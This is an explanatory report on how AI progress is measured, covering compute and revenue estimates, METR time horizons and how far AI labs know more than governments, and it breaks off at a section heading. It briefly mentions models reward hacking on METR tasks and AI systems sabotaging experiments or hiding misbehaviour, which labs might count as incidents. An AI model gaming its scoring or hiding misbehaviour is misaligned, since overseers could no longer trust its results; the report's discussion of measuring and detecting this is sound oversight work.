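# Who collects AI progress indicators, and what AI labs know that governments do not

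## What the indicators are and who can see them

Indicators of AI progress are measurements that governments, researchers and the public use to judge how far and how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. They include test scores, estimates of computing power, company revenues, staff surveys and counts of accidents. A handful of organisations gather most of them, including the independent research groups Epoch AI and METR, and testing or reporting offices run by several governments. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), hold the rest of the data.

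People outside the labs who follow these numbers usually want to know how capable the best AI is now, how fast it is improving, and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. One answer doesn't imply another, since a model may do very well on tests while progress slows, and progress may speed up only because a lab bought more chips.

AI progress has never been easy to measure. Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020) interviews three creators of the AI Index, a statistical compendium. One of them, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, asked readers to imagine a car industry that had never standardised horsepower. One maker would advertise in "foxpower" and another in "flypower", and buyers could not compare them. His colleague Ray Perrault added that the people who supply the figures often have a stake in them. For example, those who want more public funding have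 reason to pick numbers that suggest underinvestment.

### Four families of indicator

Inputs are the resources that go into building AI: computing power (compute), money and skilled staff. Revenue counts as an input because it pays for the next round of chips, and outsiders can follow it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, May 2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to that point. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a lab uses to train a model, is harder for outsiders to find out. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which tries to explain an unusually large jump in ability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models and relied instead on Epoch AI's general trend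 and some leaked information.

Capability indicators measure what models can do. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score. These are the indicators that newspapers report. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the skills that matter for AI research and development (R&D) are improving fast in public models and becoming harder to measure as they improve.

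AI research acceleration is how much faster a lab's models improve than in an earlier reference period, particularly because of help from AI. The leading example of a measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated the lab's recent progress at about twice its former pace.

Incidents are events in which an AI system causes harm, comes close to causing it, or works against the people running it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs count how often AI systems try to subvert the lab's own research, for instance by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour. To keep this count, a lab must decide what qualifies and build the means to detect it. A low number may therefore reflect well-behaved models or poor detection, and an outsider who sees only the number cannot tell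 which.

### Why research acceleration matters most for takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI may advance very quickly, mainly because AI does the research that improves AI. AI systems find better ways to train AI, those methods produce more capable systems, and those systems find further improvements. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, around the clock, as long as it had the compute.

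In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up improvements in methods to double a lab's pace of progress. She is on METR's staff but had no part in its Anthropic study and did not see the unredacted text. She treats a model's overall capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If each supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If methods supplied two-thirds of past growth, the factor is 2.5. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

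Better methods come in turn from researchers' labour and from experiments, and experiments need compute too. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the left side takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. As researchers use up the easier ideas, the requirement rises further, perhaps to ten times. She calls this estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff have informally reported. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

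Cotra calls this "naive", and there are decent reasons to agree. Chan and colleagues note that compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could weaken the loop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, raises the possibility that labs may need more and more automation just to maintain the present pace, in which case heavy use of AI in research would not be a sign of takeoff.

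Neither inputs nor capability scores can settle that dispute. A jump in test scores looks the same from outside whether a lab trained a bigger model or its AI systems found a better method. Only evidence about the research process can distinguish the two, and labs keep nearly all of it to themselves. The same review lists the most informative kinds, all proprietary, as internal productivity metrics, commit logs (the dated record of every change to a lab's code) and analysis of the research pipeline. When METR examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, it found that the report's case relied heavily on evidence the public could not inspect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

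The evidence that does become public is indirect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but acknowledged that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to that one figure and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though he noted that others at METR disagree. Surveys are just as open to interpretation. Respondents to one by METR (2026) said AI tools typically made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR had tentative reasons to think even those answers were too high.

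### Who can see what

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows much more than the other. AI labs know much more about AI progress than governments, which must decide whether to regulate, prepare or leave things alone.

Much of the asymmetry concerns internal models, which a lab has built and may be using but has not released. A lab can use such a model for its own research well before any customer sees it. Anthropic's chart of code output marks separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the best models that most Anthropic employees could use with the best that the public could use, day by day from late February to late September 2026. It finds an average gap of about five points on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The comparison was possible only because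 METR published the underlying chart in November, after the period had ended.

Information about AI progress sits at one of four levels of access.

Public information consists of tests of released models and documents that labs publish by choice or because they have to. These documents are mainly system cards, in which a lab describes a model's tests, abilities and risks, and risk reports, in which it periodically presents its argument and evidence about the risks of all its models, including internal ones.

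An evaluator that has an agreement with a lab sees more, on terms settled with the lab. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a private one, and METR read the private one for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In exchange for access, the lab usually gets the right to redact what the evaluator publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the group depends on good working relationships with companies, that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its main assessment. The absence of criticism on some point in such a report is therefore weak evidence that all is well.

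The "government in confidence" category covers indicators that officials receive but do not publish. For instance, California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to matter well beyond the state. Chan and colleagues would have labs report more to government in confidence, including how they divide compute among research activities and how far they rely on AI in high-stakes decisions, perhaps as industry-wide totals to protect company secrets.

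Confidentiality prevents the public from checking what officials do with what they learn. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the White House's rules for reviewing frontier models were also secret, and that only big companies had read them. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's testing centre, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

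Lab-only information is everything a lab does not share with outsiders: most of its commit logs, the results of experiments in progress, and its plans for the next model.

Governments are not near the top of these levels of access. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, to give the US government a closer look (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). By then METR, a private body, was finishing a study of that subject inside Anthropic.

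The table below shows the access level of the information that each main collector gathers in the four families of indicators. "Evaluator" means evaluator under agreement, and "government" means government in confidence. A dash means the collector does not routinely gather that family.

| Collector | Inputs | Capability | AI research acceleration | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Public | Public | – | – |
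| METR | Evaluator | Public; evaluator | Evaluator; redacted version public | – |
| AISI (UK AI Security Institute) | – | Government; part public | – | – |
| CAISI (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lately renamed CAISSI) | – | Government; part public | – | – |
| Cal OES | – | – | – | Government |
| AI Office (European Commission) | Government | Government | – | Government |
| Frontier labs | Lab only; part public | Public for released models; mostly lab only for internal ones | Lab only; a few figures public | Lab only until disclosed |

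METR is the only organization outside the labs with an entry under research acceleration, and it can do that work only where a lab agrees to let it in. METR also has ties to organizations in other rows. It lists AISI as a partner, gives technical assistance to the AI Office, and runs its evaluations using model access and usage that the companies provide.

### The 2021 proposal

Clark, by then at Anthropic, and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge turned his complaint about missing measurements into a policy proposal. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI, and that their habit of convening experts when something came up was too slow. Governments had no regular measure of AI comparable to the inflation figure they use to help steer an economy.

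The proposed remedy was a permanent capacity, largely inside government, to measure AI. Officials would test deployed systems for harm, as the US standards agency NIST had done in 2019 when it compared more than a hundred facial recognition systems. They would follow research through publication counts and benchmark results, and track who controlled the talent, data and compute. Compute was especially attractive as an early warning. Language models were known to become more capable as more compute went into them, so a government that watched where large amounts were in use could tell which companies would soon have highly capable systems.

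The proposal's list of things to monitor does not include AI's own contribution to AI research. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark also said that governments would not seek privileged access to corporate information beyond what a standard customer could expect, though they allowed that companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging security threats. This limit now looks like the proposal's weakest point, because a customer in 2026 can test a released model as much as its budget allows and still learn little about the internal model that is helping to build its successor.

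Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not act, companies would exploit the lack of oversight to deploy AI that harmed other people, and governments would have no tools to respond. The information gap between companies and governments would widen until deployments surprised policymakers, who would respond with hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws. Others would then fill the gap, most likely privately funded bodies whose measurements suited narrow commercial interests.

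Governments did act in part, by founding AISI and CAISI, so 2026 is not a clean test of either warning. Still, the warning about asymmetry fits research acceleration well, because labs hold the best evidence and decide how much of it others may publish. The fear of commercial capture fits less well so far. METR relies on the labs, yet it publicly judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

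## Estimating computing power and spending from outside

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor computing power, but the record that the UK government and the Stanford AI Index now cite comes from a private nonprofit, Epoch AI. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected details of hundreds of machine-learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers set up an organisation to do the work on a larger scale after their 2022 paper on training compute did well. By late November 2026, its models database had over 3,700 entries, the oldest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

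Much of Epoch AI's early money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The group gives its data away and sells custom research and briefings. Its dashboard of headline figures, *Trends in AI*, advertises these services beside the line "Trusted by leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind, and governments worldwide", so some of the companies the group measures may also be customers.

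Papers and technical reports supply most of its data on models, and companies' financial reports supply much of its data on chip sales. For data centres, it relies on satellite images and building permits. For the labs' finances, it often has little besides press reports.

### Sizing a training run

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip carries out. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to estimate training compute when a lab doesn't disclose it.

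One is to count the operations. A language model is made of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

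Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, on about 9 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 3.4 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure in the database. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

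Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

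Suppose an outsider knows the type and number of chips but has to guess their utilisation and the length of the training run. Assuming 30% utilisation for 60 days gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Assuming 50% for 120 days gives 5.2 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much.

Outsiders often don't know which chips a lab used or how it used them. An Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. A wrong guess about the number format therefore doubles or halves the estimate. Because chip-based estimates depend on such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information.

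When a lab reveals neither the model's size nor the hardware, the group can estimate compute from test scores. For each of many tests, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. This assumes that the new model's developers were about as efficient as those of the models on the curve, so a lab with better methods will appear to have used more compute than it did. The group warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

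Each entry in the database has a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

### What the labs stopped publishing

OpenAI published the number of parameters and training tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, so anyone could multiply them to estimate the training compute. In 2023, it withheld GPT-4's size, the details of its training data, and the hardware and compute used to train it. Other leading labs now also disclose little about their best models.

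Some of the missing information has leaked. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation the hardware formula gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is reasonable but depends on second-hand reports, and Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry.

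Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that also appears in EU law, and its estimates are less precise for models whose developers disclosed less. The estimates for Nemotron-4 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra are high-precision because their developers published sizes and token counts. Those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are low-precision, and the figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from test scores. Epoch gives no figure for GPT-4.1, but placed it above the threshold because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. That conclusion is probably right, since the threshold is low, but better performance is weak evidence of more compute.

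Labs still occasionally disclose details about training. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This is useful, but it gives only a ceiling on the computing power used, and Anthropic shared it privately with one writer.

The best-known trend in the field is the growth of training compute for frontier language models, which Epoch AI, as of 5 November 2026, put at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The long-run figure is solid enough, but the recent part of the trend is much less certain, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. Epoch AI's summary of key findings still lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July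 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Had the trend continued, the record would now be above 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Missing data is a likelier explanation for the gap than a real slowdown, since the labs' supply of chips kept growing, but the two would look the same from outside.

### Finding data centres from above

A data centre is much harder to hide than a training run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds sites through news stories, company announcements and social media, and sometimes by noticing a building next to one it was already studying. The group then checks satellite images for signs of an AI data centre, such as large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Images taken over time show when crews cleared the land and when the roofs went on. Local permits add details that images cannot show, such as the capacity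 of each diesel generator.

Analysts estimate a site's computing power mainly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts count the fans, measure their diameter and work out how much heat the site can remove. They use that figure to estimate the power available to the computing equipment, and then the number of chips it can run. If they don't know which chips are inside, they assume the types that the owner was acquiring a quarter earlier. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's peak performance.

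Outside estimates of a data center's power can be surprisingly accurate. For a Google site in Omaha, the cooling model's estimate almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the group settled on 147. It estimates that 80% of its figures for the power used for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a much smaller margin of error than for most estimates of closed models' training compute.

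The group once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, so the cooling model doesn't work on them. The database also misses many sites. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

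Outsiders can check most of this with some effort. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the group publishes its method but gives little detail on how to interpret the images. SemiAnalysis sells a rival model to companies.

The largest known site in Epoch AI's November figures is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site with the equivalent of 80,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months (June 2026) and the record for power every ten months (September 2026). Capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Growth across the whole industry is slower, with the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year (Epoch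 AI, 29 October).

### Who is using the chips

The number of chips in a building doesn't show whose models they run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Tenants also change, and a satellite photograph wouldn't show it. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, built Colossus 1 for its own models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

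The global total is also not a measure of the labs' computing power. The five labs with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like recommendation systems, image generators and smaller developers' models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much each of the five used in December 2025:

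| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its capacity over time in units of power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that these figures cover only the power for computing equipment. If they cover whole facilities, including cooling, the estimated number of chips would be a sixth to a third lower.

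SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-studied sites. Google's is wide because Epoch AI has a fair idea of how many chips Google owns but has to guess how many go to DeepMind and how many to cloud customers or Google's other products. For Anthropic, the evidence that the group gathered in May included an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's computing power at 1.4 gigawatts. That figure is a competitor's guess, but the group also had reports of Anthropic's cloud bills and its own study of a large Amazon site in Indiana.

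### Revenue and spending

AI companies' finances are easier to track than their computing power, and the financial figures are more recent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) launched a database of revenue, funding, staff and compute spending. Epoch AI takes revenue figures from company disclosures and media reports and converts them into run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

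*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. At that pace it would grow about 7.5-fold in a year, close to the eightfold rate Todd calculated in May. Growth may have slowed during the year, since the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. However, You and Bye caution that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

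OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI books only its own share, while Anthropic books the full price. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's and makes the date on which one overtook the other fairly arbitrary. The difference matters less for growth rates, provided neither company changes its accounting or the share of its sales made through cloud providers.

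Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported on 18 November that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. Information on how companies divide their spending is less complete. For Anthropic's 2025 costs, Epoch AI had to use figures reported by the news site The Information, which did not separate out staff costs. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it could use the filings they made to sell shares to the public, so in this respect outsiders know more about two smaller companies than about Anthropic, one of the leaders.

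### What the inputs leave out

A lab can use a chip to train its next model, run research experiments or serve customers. These uses look alike from outside, and labs closely guard how they divide their compute. A lab could move a tenth of its chips from serving customers to research without any change visible in satellite images or financial accounts. According to Epoch AI, reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers in 2025, with a larger share for research the year before. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

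GPT-5 shows that training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. Labs used to spend about a hundred times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason at length. The new methods cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In Epoch's example, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

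The size of OpenAI's final training runs was a misleading measure of its progress, because it suggested the company was going backwards. Total spending was a better measure, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of that paid for experiments. But neither measure shows a tenfold gain in efficiency, which people outside the company learned of by testing the models.

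It isn't even clear what to count. If a lab uses a large model to write training material for a small one, the cost of training the large model arguably counts toward both models.

Outsiders have argued, with little information, over how much computing power went into training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model of April 2026. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* made an estimate using the hardware formula. Leading labs had one to two gigawatts each in late 2025, so Anthropic might have used 300 megawatts for a single training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, for a peak of 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% utilisation gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The power, time and utilisation are all guesses.

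The commenter also matched the compute to a plausible model with 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. Counting the operations for that model gives about 1.0 × 10²⁷, but this doesn't confirm the compute estimate, because the commenter worked out the number of parameters from that estimate.

Others started from the model's size or price. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suggested a generation of models with more than 10 trillion parameters, but claimed no inside information. Todd noted that Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor and took this as a hint that it was about five times larger. A commenter on *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions* expected the fivefold increase to be in active parameters, which would raise the training compute directly. But price is an unreliable guide, since a lab that is short of chips can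 charge as much as its customers will pay. Estimates differ widely even for older models. In the thread where the hardware estimate appeared, one participant put GPT-5 at 300 to 900 billion parameters and another at about 2 trillion, based partly on a slide shown by Nvidia's chief executive.

The dispute matters because it affects how we explain Mythos's jump in ability. Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute was one of the two most likely explanations, and a lab can't repeat such an increase every few months. If the increase was ordinary, better methods probably explain more of the jump. An estimate of 1.0 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP doesn't settle whether the increase was unusual. Extending the industry's fivefold annual trend from Grok 4 gives about 1.7 × 10²⁷ for April 2026, so by that measure Mythos's compute was not unusually large. Based on Anthropic's statement about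 Sonnet 3.7, Mythos used at least ten times as much compute as that model a little over thirteen months later, when the trend would give about six times. But Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line and Mythos sits above its largest, so that comparison overstates how fast the company scaled up.

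## Measuring what released models can do

Anyone with an account can test a released model, so outsiders know much more about what these models can do than about the chips behind them. Turning the test results into a measure of progress is harder. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. It is informative only while models pass some of it and fail the rest, and models have been taking less and less time to pass nearly all of each new one. METR and Epoch AI have each built a measure that outlasts any single benchmark. METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of skilled human work, and Epoch AI's ECI measures it in points.

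### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks that a computer program could score. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took from a minute to about 30 hours and came mostly from a collection called HCAST. The other seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

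METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks against the clock. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they get the same instructions as the AI, with no inside knowledge of the project. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. (For times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours.)

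Next, the model attempts the tasks. A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and receive their output. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose the scaffold using a small practice set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in the main set. They also look for runs with reward hacking, where the model gets its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them. The work usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

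Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(length).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how much the odds fall each time the length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p is one half, which occurs when log₂(length) = α/β.

Here is an example with invented data. A model attempts five tasks of each length, six times each.

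| Task length | Successes in 30 runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 1 to 4 |

The model's odds of success halve every time the task length doubles, so they are even at one hour. Its 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, although none of the tasks took that long. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, is 15 minutes. In METR's real data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

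The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at a model's horizon is an average, and the model's success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model will often either handle a particular kind of two-hour job reliably or be unable to do it at all.

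### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and may have doubled faster in 2024. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

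| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (partly from original scores) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR estimated fewer models with the revised tasks, but the two sets of models mostly overlap, and the change in trend comes from the models' new scores. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. A doubling time quoted to the nearest month therefore reflects METR's choice of tasks as well as AI progress.

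The revision doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the number literally, because there were few long tasks and many of their human times were guesses.

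In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated its time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The interval starts well below 16 hours, so "at least" reflects the limit of the test more than a lower bound on the model's horizon.

Estimates become imprecise when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available. In the invented example, suppose a later model succeeds in 26 of its 30 runs on the four-hour tasks, the longest in the set. Its odds of success are 6.5 to 1. If the odds still halve with each doubling of task length, the model would have even odds on a 26-hour task. With two fewer successes the estimate would be 16 hours, and with two more it would be 56. A few lucky runs or one faulty task can move the estimate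 by a factor of two or three.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded by building harder tests. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new tasks, some that a program can check and others that require judgement. On the checkable tasks, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

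A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the update is hard to read as evidence of a new acceleration. It does show that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continued for most of another year and on harder tasks, which nobody could have established with the old set of tasks.

The 27-hour score is not directly comparable with older scores, such as the 5.3 hours that the January revision gave Claude Opus 4.5, because the tasks differ. Going from 5.3 to 27 hours in roughly a year would imply a doubling time of about five months, which is longer than METR's own estimate. In January Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by March she felt that her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure is close to her January guess, but that comparison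 is also inexact because the tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind.

The results on judgement were weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and well-known sceptic of AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

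One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works well where a computer can check success at once, as in coding and mathematics, and poorly where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. This matters a lot for takeoff, because an AI that runs a lab's research must choose good experiments as well as carry them out. The weakness may be temporary, since models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, but for now the 27-hour figure applies to checkable work.

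Testing is also becoming slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a set of tasks that reaches twice the best current model's horizon lasts less than four months, and timing people on each task in its replacement takes twice as many hours. Judgement tasks have no automatic scoring, so experts must read each answer.

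### Are the human hours right?

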